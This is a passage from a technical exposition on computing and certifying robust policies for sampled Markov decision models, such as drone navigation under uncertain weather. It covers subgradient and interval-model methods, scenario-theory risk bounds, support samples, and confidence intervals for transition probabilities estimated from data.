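A fixed list of fully known models makes the problem easier than general partial observation. No algorithm can approximate the best achievable probability in every POMDP, but Chatterjee and colleagues give an algorithm that does so for any multiple-environment MDP. Its memory use can grow doubly exponentially, which rules it out for 200 models of a drone. They also show how to decide whether the guaranteed probability can come arbitrarily close to 1, which takes polynomial time for a fixed number of environments.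 Theoretical work has continued with *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (2026) and, for partially observable models, *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026).

### Merging the samples into one interval model

The quickest practical method ignores the links between transitions. For each transition, the engineer takes the lowest and highest probabilities in any sample as the ends of an interval. A model checker then computes the policy with the best worst-case result when each probability can take any value in its interval. The checker solves only one model, regardless of the number of samples, N, and Rickard and colleagues found that the running time hardly changed with N.

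Because the merged model contains every sampled model, its value is a lower bound on what the policy achieves in each of them. But this bound can be very low, and in the two-route example it gives no reason to prefer the fifty-fifty policy. Each new sample can widen the intervals but never narrow them, so adding samples can only lower the bound. For the drone in uniform weather, the merged model gave a value of 0.065, a third of what Rickard and colleagues obtained by gradient steps.

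The engineer can easily remove part of this pessimism by evaluating the merged model's policy in each sampled model separately and using the lowest value. This does not help if the policy is poor because it guards against combinations of probabilities that never occur together.

Schnitzer and colleagues use the same merging step when they know each training environment only from recorded runs. They first estimate an interval for every transition in each environment, then merge the intervals across environments. They can use estimation methods that have no formal guarantee but give narrower intervals from fewer runs, because at this stage the estimates only help to choose a policy.

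### A game between policies and samples

An alternative that keeps the links between transitions is to list every deterministic memoryless policy. Picture a table with one row for each policy, one column for each sample, and the success probability in each cell. One player chooses a row and wants a high number. An opponent chooses a column and wants a low one. For the two-route example with θ equal to 0.2 or 0.8, the table is:

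| Policy | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Always right | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If the opponent sees the row before choosing a column, either row guarantees only 0.2. The first player can instead use a mixed policy, drawing the row at random so that the opponent knows only the odds. The best odds can be found efficiently by linear programming. Here they are one half for each row, which guarantees 0.5.

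The opponent also has a best set of odds, here one half for each column. Under this distribution over the samples, no policy averages more than 0.5. In general, if the POMDP in the previous part used the opponent's best odds for its hidden models, the highest average would equal the highest guaranteed probability. The solver could still return a policy with a poor worst case, because several policies may have that same average.

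The method fails because the game has too many rows, one for each deterministic policy. With |A| actions in each of |S| states, there are up to |A| to the power |S| such policies. The smallest standard benchmark that Rickard and colleagues tried, a consensus protocol with 153 states and two actions, has about 10⁴⁶. For their drone model, with 7,642 states and six actions, the number has almost 6,000 digits. Solving the game timed out on everything except a toy model with four states. In one experiment on that model, the best mixed policy guaranteed 0.333 and the best deterministic policy 0.329.

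Arming and colleagues list the same policies for a different purpose. For each policy, they compute a closed formula for the success probability over the whole parameter range, then use it to compare policies by the average probability, the highest probability or how little the probability varies. They acknowledge that this may work only for small examples.

### Following the gradient of the worst model

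Rickard and colleagues avoid the list of policies by improving one behavioural policy in small steps. Their method works as follows.

1. Start with a policy that chooses every action with equal probability.
2. Compute the policy's success probability in each of the N sampled models.
3. Select the model with the lowest value, or any one of them if there is a tie.
4. Compute how that value would change with each action probability.
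5. Move the action probabilities a short way in the direction that raises the value fastest.
6. In each state, replace the results with the nearest numbers that are non-negative and sum to one.
7. Return to step 2 with a smaller step size.

The direction in step 4 is called a subgradient because the minimum of several functions has a kink, and so no ordinary gradient, wherever the lowest function changes. The rate of change for action a in state s is proportional to the product of how often runs visit s and the probability of success after taking a there. Each step therefore changes the policy only slightly in states that runs rarely visit.

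The policy in the two-route example has only one adjustable number, the probability q of going left. The derivative of the success probability with respect to q is 2θ − 1, which is −0.6 when θ = 0.2 and 0.6 when θ = 0.8. The table starts from q = 0.9, to leave room for improvement, and uses step sizes of 0.5, 0.5/2, 0.5/3 and so on.

| Probability of left | Value at θ = 0.2 | Value at θ = 0.8 | Worst case | Next step size | Change in q |
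|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.167 | +0.1 |
| 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.125 | −0.075 |
| 0.475 | 0.515 | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.1 | +0.06 |
| 0.535 | 0.479 | 0.521 | 0.479 | | |

The first two steps raise the worst case from 0.26 to 0.44 and then to 0.47. The second step overshoots, so θ = 0.8 becomes the worst model and the direction reverses. After that, q moves back and forth around 0.5 in ever smaller steps. The worst case does not improve at every step, as the last row shows, so the program should store the best policy found so far. Step 6 has no effect here, but a first step of size 2 would have given q = −0.3, which step 6 would have replaced with 0.

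The method is certain to approach the optimum in this example. Each value is a straight line in q, so the minimum of the values at each q has a single peak. By a standard result, subgradient steps approach such a peak if their sizes shrink to zero but have an infinite sum.

With more than one decision, the values are no longer straight lines and the guarantee is lost. For the checkpoints with the numbers 2, 3 and 6, the method starts from the policy that tosses a fair coin at each checkpoint. This policy fails with probability 0.29 in both models, compared with 0.17 for the best policy. To a first approximation, any small change to it that lowers the failure probability in one model raises it equally in the other, so the gradients give no direction that improves both. Later steps may move away from such a point, but this is not guaranteed.

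Rickard and colleagues offer numerical evidence of convergence and leave the theory to later work. On a small model where they could solve the game exactly, the worst case came very close to the game's value. They had no proof that a behavioural policy could reach that value, and the example with two forks shows that sometimes it cannot. For the drone, they could only compare each step with the final result. The distance shrank steadily, which shows that the method converged, but not that it reached the optimum.

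The method also uses a discount factor, which multiplies the value of reaching the target by a number slightly below 1 for every step the run takes. Without it, the success probability can jump from 1 to 0 once a policy never chooses the only action that leads to the target. Discounting removes this jump. It also lowers the computed success probability, so the resulting λ is conservative when the aim is to reach the target.

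The main practical drawback is running time. With 200 samples, the uniform drone problem took 85,719 seconds, or nearly 24 hours, because every step requires evaluation in all the sampled models.

### Learning from simulated runs

Unlike the game and the subgradient method, which need the exact transition probabilities of every sample, reinforcement learning needs only runs, which it uses to estimate how well a policy performs and how to improve it. Meta-reinforcement learning trains a policy in this way on many environments. It ordinarily maximises the average success across them, but Schnitzer and colleagues note that this often leads to poor results in the worst environments, so they use robust versions with a different objective.

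One robust version uses the max-min objective of the scenario program. Another maximises the average over the worst fraction of environments, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The choice matters when one sample is an outlier. Suppose there are 20 training environments, one of which has an extreme storm. Policy A succeeds with probability 0.10 in the storm and 0.60 in every other environment, while policy B succeeds with probability 0.08 in the storm and 0.80 elsewhere. The max-min objective favours A. CVaR with a fraction of one quarter favours B, because the average over the worst five environments is 0.50 for A and about 0.66 for B. With N environments, CVaR is the same as max-min when the fraction is 1/N and is the ordinary average when the fraction is 1.

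Averaging over several environments also reduces the effect of estimation errors. If a policy succeeds with probability 0.5 in each of 300 environments, and the program estimates each probability from 100 runs, the lowest estimate will typically be about 0.36. A max-min method would then adjust the policy for the environment with that estimate, even though the policy does no worse there than in the others.

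In their experiments, Schnitzer and colleagues used policies computed with the max-min objective and policies from merged interval models. They report that no existing algorithm of this type gives a theoretical guarantee for new environments, so they certified the policy on separate environments.

### Controllers with a small memory

A finite-state controller is a policy with a fixed number of memory nodes. At each step, the current node and the latest observation determine the probabilities of the actions and of the next node. A controller with one node is a memoryless policy. To evaluate a controller with K nodes, the engineer has to analyse a Markov chain with up to K times as many states as the model.

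In *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) optimise such controllers for a finite set of POMDPs, one of which is the true model. Their simplest example is a robot that has to get past an obstacle in one of three places. The robot can observe only whether its current row contains the obstacle, not its own position. A controller optimised for one place hits the obstacle at least once on average when the obstacle is in at least one of the other places. A robust controller with two memory nodes has at most a 2% chance of hitting it in each of the three cases.

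The algorithm is related to the subgradient method. It finds the worst model for the current controller, takes ten gradient steps on that model, and repeats. The steps adjust the rules for both updating the memory and choosing actions. The controller's probabilities are exponentials divided by their sum, so they stay valid after each step without correction. Galesloot and colleagues warn that worst-case performance may fall from one round to the next and that the algorithm may miss the best controller. It returns the best controller it has found when time runs out.

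The algorithm finds the worst model without checking them all by grouping models in which an action has exactly the same effect in a given state. This works well if the models differ in a few discrete features, such as an obstacle's position. It would save little computation for sampled drone models with 900 continuous parameters, because two samples almost never give the same probability for a transition that depends on θ. But with a few hundred samples, evaluating the controller in every model is feasible.

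The experiments covered six families, each with between 81 and about 131,000 models. Galesloot and colleagues picked ten models from a family, gave each method an hour to compute a policy from those ten, and then measured the policy's worst case across the whole family. The table shows the results for one set of ten from a family of about 12,000 obstacle layouts. The figures are expected total rewards, so less negative is better.

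| Training method | Worst of the ten | Worst of all |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for any one of the ten | −180 | −284 |
| Gradient steps on the average of the ten | −173 | −230 |
| Gradient steps on the worst of the ten | −149 | −220 |
| Gradient steps on the worst of all | | −206 |

The advantage of training on the worst model was greater in the largest family, which describes a power-management problem. Policies trained on the worst of ten models achieved 91% of the value of those trained on the whole family, while the best competing method achieved 64%. Taking gradient steps on randomly chosen models gave much worse and very erratic results in this family, but in a family of only 140 network models it did almost as well as training on the worst model.

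Competing methods, however, did slightly better on the ten training models in two of the six families. In one of these families, which has 1,600 models, policies trained on ten models scored 23% higher on the whole family than those trained on all 1,600. Training on more models therefore does not guarantee a better policy when the search is local and has a time limit.

### Overfitting to the samples

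These methods all judge a policy by its performance in the samples, so the chosen policy can exploit peculiarities that new models will not share. In the two-route example, suppose that θ is uniform on [0.2, 0.8] and the samples are 0.70 and 0.75. The scenario program then chooses always-left and returns λ = 0.70, but this policy falls below that level in five sixths of all models. The program makes this kind of mistake whenever all the samples lie on the same side of 0.5, which has probability 1/2 for two samples, 1/16 for five and 1/512 for ten. When there are samples on both sides, the program chooses the fifty-fifty policy, which avoids this mistake.

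In larger problems, the sign to look for is a policy whose value falls below λ, the lowest sampled value, in new models more often than chance would explain. If a policy is fixed before the 200 samples are drawn, the probability that a new model gives it a lower value than all 200 is on average at most 1/201, or about 0.5%. Rickard and colleagues optimised their drone policy on 200 samples, and its value fell below λ in 7.7% of new models for one wind distribution and in 6.8% and 9.5% for the other two. The optimisation had raised the policy's value in exactly the samples that determined λ.

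The drop in a policy's score between the training models and new models is not a good basis for choosing a policy. In the obstacle family, the policy trained on the average scored 57 points lower on the full family than on the ten training models, while the policy trained on the worst model scored 71 points lower. The second policy still did better on the full family, scoring −220 compared with −230.

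Memory can make overfitting worse. A controller with enough memory could use its first few dozen moves to identify which of the 200 sampled weather patterns it is in, then switch to a policy made for that pattern. It would perform very well even in the worst of the samples, but a new day's weather would match none of them. Rickard and colleagues therefore use only memoryless policies, even though the best result on the samples may require infinite memory. A few memory nodes are a compromise, since they can distinguish a headwind from a tailwind but cannot store 200 separate plans.

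## Turning checked samples into a risk bound

Certifying a policy is simplest when it is already fixed. The engineer draws N fresh models that played no part in choosing π, computes V(π, θ) in each, and takes the lowest result as λ. With confidence 1 − β, the risk r(π, λ) is then at most

ε = 1 − β^(1/N).

If all possible models are ranked by the policy's success probability, some level q separates the worst fraction ε of them from the rest. The bound is false only if λ, the lowest of the N results, lies above q, which requires every draw to miss the worst fraction. One draw misses it with probability 1 − ε, and all N miss it with probability (1 − ε)^N. Setting this equal to β and solving for ε gives the formula. If many models have exactly the same success probability, the chance of a false bound can only be smaller.

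With 300 models and 99% confidence, the bound is 1.5%. The table gives the number of models needed for other combinations.

| Bound on the risk | 90% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 110 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 225 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 | 1,146 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 | 11,508 |
| One in a million | 2.3 million | 4.6 million | 11.5 million |

N is roughly ln(1/β)/ε, so reducing the risk tenfold takes ten times as many models, while raising the confidence from 90% to 99.999% takes only five times as many. Badings and colleagues found the same pattern in a benchmark about unreliable logic gates. From 25,000 samples, they concluded with 97.5% confidence that at least 73.3% of the models violate the requirement. Lowering the 73.3% bound by 0.03 percentage points raised the confidence to 99.99%.

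Very small risk bounds are unattainable mainly because there is too little data. Badings and colleagues processed 5,000 drone models in 9.5 minutes on a 32-core machine, so at that rate 4.6 million would take about six days. But if each model must be built from a different day's recorded weather, 4.6 million models would require more than 12,000 years of records.

### Why the size of the model does not matter

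The formula does not depend on the number of states or parameters, because each sampled model contributes a single number between 0 and 1 and the proof uses only the order of these numbers. A drone model with 900 parameters and the two-route example with one parameter both need 459 samples for a risk bound of 1% at 99% confidence.

Larger models take longer to check. In the logic-gate benchmark, checking 1,000 samples took 4 seconds for a model with about 35,000 states and 157 seconds for one with about 866,000. For both sizes, 25,000 samples placed the share of satisfactory models within a range of about 3 percentage points.

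### Discarding the worst models

Because λ is the lowest of N results, one freak storm can determine it. The engineer can decide in advance to discard the k worst results and use the next one as λ. The bound is then false only if at most k of the N draws fall in the worst share ε of models, so ε is the solution of

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) = β, with the sum running from i = 0 to k.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N. For k = 0 the equation reduces to (1 − ε)^N = β. The table applies the equation to 300 models at 99% confidence. The values of λ are invented. The last column is the product (1 − ε)λ, the guaranteed success probability of a single mission.

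| Results discarded | λ | Bound on the risk | (1 − ε)λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 1.5% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 2.2% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.8% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 4.3% | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 6.6% | 0.65 |

Discarding one result is worthwhile here, since λ rises by 0.24 while the risk bound rises by 0.7 percentage points. Discarding ten results instead of five gains much less.

An engineer who picks a row after seeing the whole table needs all five bounds to hold at once. A simple remedy is to give each row a fifth of β, which raises the first row's bound from 1.5% to 2.1%.

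This correction is unnecessary if λ is fixed in advance, for example by a customer who demands 0.6, because a fixed λ has only one true risk. The engineer counts the models in which the policy falls short of λ and uses that count as k in the equation. In the invented example, two models fall below 0.6, so the risk is at most 2.8%. Statisticians call this the exact binomial bound or Clopper–Pearson bound. The bound is too low only if the count is unusually low, and the equation limits the probability of that to β.

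### Guarantees for per-model policies

The argument also works for the per-model claim, because the best achievable success probability, max over π of V(π, θ), is also one number per model and can replace V(π, θ).

Badings and colleagues reach this result through the scenario approach. In their scenario program the only variable is the level λ, because a model checker has already found the best policy for each sample. A theorem from 2008 covers convex programs, in which every local optimum is also a global one. For a convex program with d variables, the probability that the risk exceeds ε is at most

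Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), with the sum running from i = 0 to d − 1.

With d = 1 this is (1 − ε)^N, as before. Theorem 1 of Rickard and colleagues therefore bounds the risk by 1 − β^(1/N) when λ is the lowest of the N per-model optima. Their comparison used 200 samples and β = 10⁻⁵, so the bound is 5.6%. For the drone in uniform weather, the certificate is that a policy with a success probability of at least 0.301 exists for at least 94.4% of weather conditions.

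A larger sample lowers the risk but tends to give a looser limit. Badings and colleagues showed this for an upper limit on an expected cost in a file-transfer protocol. They repeated the sampling 10,000 times and each time set the limit to the highest cost in the sample. At 99% confidence, 1,000 samples guarantee that at least 99.54% of models stay within the limit, and 10,000 samples guarantee at least 99.95%. The limits from the larger samples were higher on average and varied less.

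Their Theorem 2 applies when the level is fixed in advance and some samples may fail. It uses the equation from the previous part, with k equal to the number of failures and β/N instead of β on the right-hand side.

### A bound that is too cautious

In the paper's worked example, 2 of 10 sampled models violate the requirement. At 90% confidence, Theorem 2 guarantees that at least 38.8% of all models satisfy it. The exact binomial bound gives 55%.

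The whole gap comes from dividing β by N. With ten samples, this reduces the permitted error from 10% to 1%, and the binomial bound at 99% confidence gives the same 38.8%. Badings and colleagues divide by N because they treat the failing samples as discarded and do not know beforehand how many there will be. They therefore prove a bound for every possible number of discarded samples and require all N bounds to hold together, which is stronger than necessary for a fixed λ.

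A comparison with Theorem 1 gives another sign that Theorem 2 is too cautious. If none of the ten samples fails, Theorem 2 guarantees 63.1% for a level fixed in advance, while Theorem 1 guarantees 79.4% for a level chosen after seeing the results. Fixing the level in advance should never make the guarantee worse.

The caution is useful to an engineer who wants to choose λ after seeing the results. All N bounds hold simultaneously, so the engineer may discard any number of the worst results and use the corresponding bound.

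A bound with 90% confidence can be false for a particular sample, and the worked example may be such a case. It continues the small Markov chain from earlier in the paper, where 50.5% of models satisfy the requirement if the limit is 0.13. If the example keeps that limit, the binomial bound of 55% is higher than the true share. When the true share is 50.5%, at least eight of ten sampled models satisfy the requirement about 6% of the time, which is within the 10% that 90% confidence allows.

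The difference between the two bounds shrinks as the sample grows. For 20 failures in 100 samples at 90% confidence, Theorem 2 guarantees 65% and the binomial bound 74%.

### The correction of the 2020 paper

The 2022 version of the paper by Badings and colleagues revises both theorems of Cubuktepe and colleagues. The earlier Theorem 1 used d = 2 for the number of variables, which included λ and an upper bound on the reachability probabilities. Because λ was a constant, d should have been 1, so the formula was valid but needlessly pessimistic.

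The change to Theorem 2 corrects a technical error that Badings and colleagues do not describe in detail. From a comparison of the proofs, the error appears to be that the 2020 proof applies a theorem on discarded samples as if the number discarded were known in advance, when it depends on how many samples fail. The new proof allows for this by dividing β by N.

Even so, figures that engineers computed from the old formula for a fixed λ are safe, because the old formula always gives a weaker guarantee than the exact binomial bound, which is valid. For 2 failures in 10 at 90% confidence, the old formula gives 36.6%, even lower than the corrected version.

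### The drone experiment

Badings and colleagues applied Theorem 2 to the drone with about 900 parameters. They required at least a 0.9 probability of reaching the target safely and asked on what share of days some policy achieves this. With uniformly distributed weather, the share is at least 90.6% at 99.99% confidence. When wind towards the north or west is twice as likely as wind in other directions, the share is about 77%.

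The paper's main text gives a sample size of 1,000 for this experiment, but the table's caption and the sentence about running time give 5,000. The paper reports that, at 90% confidence, at least 91.1% of days are satisfactory and at least 5.8% are unsatisfactory, which leaves 3% undecided. The formula would leave about 6% undecided with 1,000 samples and 3% with 5,000, so the correct number is 5,000.

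These figures imply that about 360 of the 5,000 models, or 7%, violated the requirement. The exact binomial bound for that count at 99.99% confidence would be about 91.3% instead of 90.6%. With thousands of samples, the unnecessary division by N lowers the bound only slightly.

### When the same samples have shaped the policy

The simple bound is not valid if the policy was optimised on the same N models. For the three drone policies that Rickard and colleagues optimised on 200 samples, it would put the risk at no more than 5.6% at β = 10⁻⁵. All three policies fell below λ in more than 5.6% of new models, although a valid bound at this β should fail with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000.

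The 2008 theorem does not help either. The drone policy has more than 38,000 free action probabilities, so with 200 samples the sum in the theorem covers every possible outcome and equals 1. The theorem also requires a convex program, and this program is not convex.

A more useful quantity is the number of support samples, which are samples whose removal would change the solution of the scenario program. For example, suppose the left and right routes have separate winds, and the engineer has sampled three models.

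| Sampled model | Success on the left | Success on the right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The policy that goes left with probability 0.375 succeeds with probability 0.55 in A and B and 0.6 in C, and no policy has a better worst case. Removing C doesn't change this result. If either A or B is removed instead, a policy can achieve 0.6 in both remaining models. So only A and B are support samples.

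If few samples determined the solution, most of the others are nearly as good as fresh tests that the policy has passed. Simone Garatti and Marco Campi turned this idea into a bound in *Risk and Complexity in Scenario Optimization* (2022), which Rickard and colleagues use. Its simplest form gives only an upper limit on the risk. For k support samples, ε is the solution of

C(N, k)(1 − ε)^(N−k) = (β/N) Σ C(m, k)(1 − ε)^(m−k), with the sum running from m = k to N − 1.

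The engineer solves the program first, counts the support samples and then finds ε numerically. For 200 samples and β = 10⁻⁵, the results are:

| Support samples | Share of all samples | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 1% | 9.4% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 16.7% |
| 20 | 10% | 24.1% |
| 50 | 25% | 42.4% |

As N grows, the bound approaches k/N. Rickard and colleagues use a version that also gives a lower limit on the risk. Sharing β between the two limits raises the upper one slightly. Their upper limit for the drone in uniform weather is 24.5%, which corresponds to 20 support samples. The lower limit for 20 support samples is about 2.5%, and the measured risk of 7.7% lies between the two.

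The other methods of computing a single policy count support samples differently. In the game between policies and samples, the support samples are those that the opponent chooses with positive probability. For the merged interval model, Rickard and colleagues count every sample that sets an endpoint of at least one interval. With thousands of transitions, nearly every sample does so, and the bound on the risk was therefore 100% in every benchmark except the four-state toy model.

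### Non-degeneracy

The two-sided bound requires the program to be non-degenerate, meaning that the support samples alone must give the same solution as all the samples. The original two-route example fails this condition. If the samples include at least two values of θ on each side of 0.5, the solution is the fifty-fifty policy with λ = 0.5. Removing any single sample leaves this solution unchanged, so there are no support samples. But without any samples the program could return λ = 1, so the support samples alone do not reproduce the solution.

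Repeated constraints cause the same problem. *Scen-Opt* (2026) gives the example of a support constraint that appears several times, so removing any one copy has no effect. Drawing with replacement from a short list of recorded days produces such copies.

For convex problems, the condition is often mild. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) notes that it often reduces to requiring that the distribution has no concentrated mass. The two-route example is an exception because it is degenerate even though θ has a continuous distribution.

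Later theory removes the condition for the upper limit. The engineer looks for a support list, a set of samples that gives the same solution as the full set but would give a different one if any sample were removed. In the two-route example, one sample from each side of 0.5 is enough. With 200 samples and β = 10⁻⁵, the bound for k = 2 is 9.4%, while the actual risk of the fifty-fifty policy is zero.

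Dropping the condition used to require a looser bound. For the interval models, Rickard and colleagues apply a 2018 bound that does not need the condition. For 20 support samples out of 200, that bound would be 35.7%, compared with 24.1% under the newer theory.

### Active samples and support samples

Rickard and colleagues do not find the support samples of their subgradient policy by removing samples. They count the active ones, meaning the samples in which the policy's success probability equals λ, and argue that in a non-degenerate problem these are the support samples. This does not follow if the program is not convex. Suppose there are two candidate policies and two sampled models:

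| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 |

If the engineer may not randomise, the best choice is A, with λ = 0.5. Only model 1 is active, because A achieves 0.9 in model 2. But without model 2 the engineer would choose B and claim 0.9, so model 2 is also a support sample. Even though the problem is non-degenerate, counting active samples gives one support sample instead of two, which makes the bound on the risk too low.

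Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* that inactive samples can belong to a support list in non-convex programs.

The published results contain evidence that the count can also be too high. For the drone with wind towards the west, Rickard and colleagues report a bound of 44.0%, which corresponds to 52 active samples. If all 52 were support samples of an exact solution to a non-degenerate problem, the theorem's lower limit on the risk would be 12%, but the measured risk was 6.8%. In one version of the consensus protocol, the bound of 51.6% corresponds to 66 active samples and a lower limit of about 17%, but the measured risk was 0.2%.

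So in at least these two cases, the theorem's conditions did not hold or the count was wrong. One likely reason is that computed values are seldom exactly equal, so the count depends on a tolerance, which was 10⁻⁴ in these experiments. Overcounting cannot make the upper limit too low, because the limit rises with k. All the measured risks for the subgradient policies were below the reported upper limits, but this does not prove that the limits are valid at 99.999% confidence.

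### What a local optimiser would have to satisfy

*Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) gives three reasons why researchers long considered the scenario approach inapplicable to non-convex problems. These problems are often degenerate, there may be no useful limit on the number of support samples, and finding the optimum is intractable. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) supports the second reason with an example in which the number of support constraints has no upper limit.

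Newer theory deals with the first two obstacles because it does not require non-degeneracy and lets the engineer count the support samples after solving the program. The third obstacle remains because, as Gallo and colleagues point out, the general bound applies to the optimal solution, but the subgradient method may stop at a policy that is only locally optimal.

The final policy from a local method can also depend on sampled models that are not active at the end. For example, the worst model at step 3 affects the direction of that step and may determine which local optimum the method reaches. The final policy may do well in that model, so the model is not active, but removing it and running the method again could still give a different policy.

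The direct way to find a support list is to remove one sample, solve the program again, put the sample back if the solution changes, and go on to the next. Gallo and colleagues did this for a scheduling problem with four power generators, which took more than four and a half hours on average. For the drone policy, it would take 200 runs of nearly 24 hours each.

For their scheduling problem, Gallo and colleagues found a shortcut that takes half a millisecond and also covers suboptimal solutions. It requires the uncertainty to enter each constraint as a separate term that does not interact with the decision. Electricity demand meets this requirement, but in a policy problem the effect of the wind depends on which actions the policy chooses.

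### A bound that works for any optimiser

Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, take a more general approach that does not require an optimum. They consider any rule that selects a subset of the samples. The rule has the preference property if deleting samples outside the selected subset does not change the selection. *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (2026) explains informally that such a rule cannot "change its mind".

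With this property alone, the formula from the previous parts, with k as the size of the selected subset, bounds the probability that a new sample would change the subset. To bound the risk, Campi and Garatti also require that every new model in which the policy falls short of λ changes the subset.

An ordinary run of the subgradient method guarantees neither condition. But *Learning by Compression* (2026) describes earlier work on a meta-algorithm that turns any learning algorithm into a selection rule with the preference property. For policies, such a procedure could work as follows.

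1. Start with an empty set T, an arbitrary policy and the level λ = 1.
2. Evaluate the current policy in every sampled model outside T. If it reaches λ in all of them, stop.
3. Otherwise, add the model with the lowest success probability to T.
4. Run the optimiser from scratch on the models in T only, and set λ to the lowest success probability in T. Return to step 2.

Step 3 never picked any model that is outside T at the end. Deleting such a model would leave every step unchanged, so the preference property holds. A new model in which the final policy falls short of λ would enter T, so the second condition holds too. The optimiser can be arbitrarily crude, provided that it always returns the same policy for the same set T, which requires fixing the random seed and the rule for breaking ties.

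The procedure need not be slow. If T grows to 20 models, the optimiser has run on sets of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20 models, or 210 in total. This is about as much work as one run on all 200 samples, assuming that each run takes the same number of steps. At β = 10⁻⁵, the bound is 24.1% if T has 20 models and 42.4% if it has 50.

Discarding samples is harder to combine with optimisation, because removing the worst storm and optimising again changes the policy as well as raising λ. For convex programs with d variables, discarding k samples multiplies the standard bound on the probability of error by C(k + d − 1, k) and extends the sum in that bound to k + d − 1. The factor is 1 for the per-model claim, where d = 1, but very large for a policy with thousands of variables. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (2020) studies a scheme that discards samples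 over a series of programs, also in the convex case. Rickard and colleagues leave discarding for future work.

### Reusing the samples or splitting them

The alternative is to keep some models out of the optimisation. The policy is then fixed from the point of view of the held-out models, and the simple bound applies without any condition on convexity, degeneracy or the optimiser. For the drone in uniform weather, with β = 10⁻⁵, the options are:

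| Samples for optimisation | Held-out models | Bound on the risk | Level λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | none | 24.5% | 0.195 |
| 100 | 100 | 10.9% | lowest held-out result |
| 50 | 150 | 7.4% | lowest held-out result |
| 200 | 200 new ones | 5.6% | lowest held-out result |

The bounds in the last three rows are much lower, but they apply to a different λ. The policy computed from all 200 samples has a measured risk of 7.7%, so about eight of 100 held-out models would give a result below 0.195, and the lowest of these results would become the new λ. Finding out how far below 0.195 it would be requires running the check.

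For a fairer comparison, the engineer can fix λ = 0.195 before looking at the held-out models. With eight failures in 100, the binomial bound then gives a risk of at most 25%, almost the same as the 24.5% from reusing the samples. This assumes that a policy optimised on only 100 samples would do as well as the original. But the held-out bound does not depend on counting support samples correctly. With 1,000 held-out models and 77 failures, the bound would fall to about 12%.

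Reusing the samples gives a smaller risk bound than splitting them evenly only if very few samples determine the policy. With 200 samples and β = 10⁻⁵, the bound is smaller for up to three support samples, and the policy also benefits from being optimised on all 200 models. Having so few support samples is plausible for a policy with a handful of adjustable numbers, but less so for one with tens of thousands.

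If the models come from a simulator, it can generate more for checking, so there is no fixed supply to divide. Evaluating a finished policy also takes much less computation than finding one. Even if evaluation took five seconds per drone model, as long as finding a best policy for that model, checking the 1,146 models required for a risk of 1% at 99.999% confidence would take about an hour and a half, compared with nearly 24 hours for the optimisation.

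When records are scarce, holding out days for the certificate leaves the optimiser fewer to learn from. Splitting 40 independent days evenly leaves 20 for the certificate, which limits the risk to 21% at 99% confidence. Using 30 for the certificate lowers this limit to 14%, but leaves only ten for choosing the policy. Either way, the stated confidence holds only if the engineer uses the held-out days once, to check a policy that is already final.

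## Certifying a policy when environments are known only from data

The held-out check uses the policy's success probability V(π, θ) in each sampled environment. A model checker can compute this only if the engineer knows every transition probability, but often the engineer can only run the system. For example, a drone team can record a day's flights but can't observe that day's true drift probabilities. The team is then uncertain both because it has sampled only N environments and because it knows each one only from a limited number of flights.

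Schnitzer and colleagues cover both with a single certificate. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Draw environments from P and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Compute one policy from runs in the training environments.
3. Record runs in each held-out environment and convert the transition counts into intervals for the transition probabilities.
4. Compute a lower bound on the policy's success probability in each held-out environment.
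5. Take the lowest of these N bounds as λ and bound the risk r(π, λ).

Step 2 can use any method, such as merging interval models or meta-reinforcement learning.

### From counts to intervals

A recorded run is a list of steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Suppose a drone flew north from one cell 1,000 times on a given day and drifted east on 100 of those moves. The estimated drift probability is 0.1, and the engineer needs an interval around it that almost certainly contains the true value.

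"Almost certainly" has to apply to the whole model. Let γ be the permitted probability that the intervals for one environment miss at least one true transition probability. If n transitions are unknown, each interval may miss with probability at most γ/n, so the probability that at least one misses is at most the sum of these, which is γ. Schnitzer and colleagues set γ = 10⁻⁴, so with 100 unknown transitions each interval may miss with probability at most one in a million.

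The traditional choice is Hoeffding's inequality. For H tries, it gives an interval that extends √(ln(2n/γ)/(2H)) on each side of the estimate, which is 0.085 here. This margin is the same for every estimate, although observed frequencies vary less when the true probability is near 0 or 1. Schnitzer and colleagues use the Wilson interval with continuity correction, which takes this into account. It contains every probability p for which

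|p̂ − p| − 1/(2H) ≤ z·√(p(1 − p)/H),

where p̂ is the observed frequency and z comes from the normal distribution (4.89 for an error of one in a million). The table also shows the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities.

| Method | Lower end | Upper end | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.015 | 0.185 | 0.170 |
| Wilson with continuity correction | 0.062 | 0.157 | 0.095 |
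| Clopper–Pearson | 0.060 | 0.153 | 0.094 |

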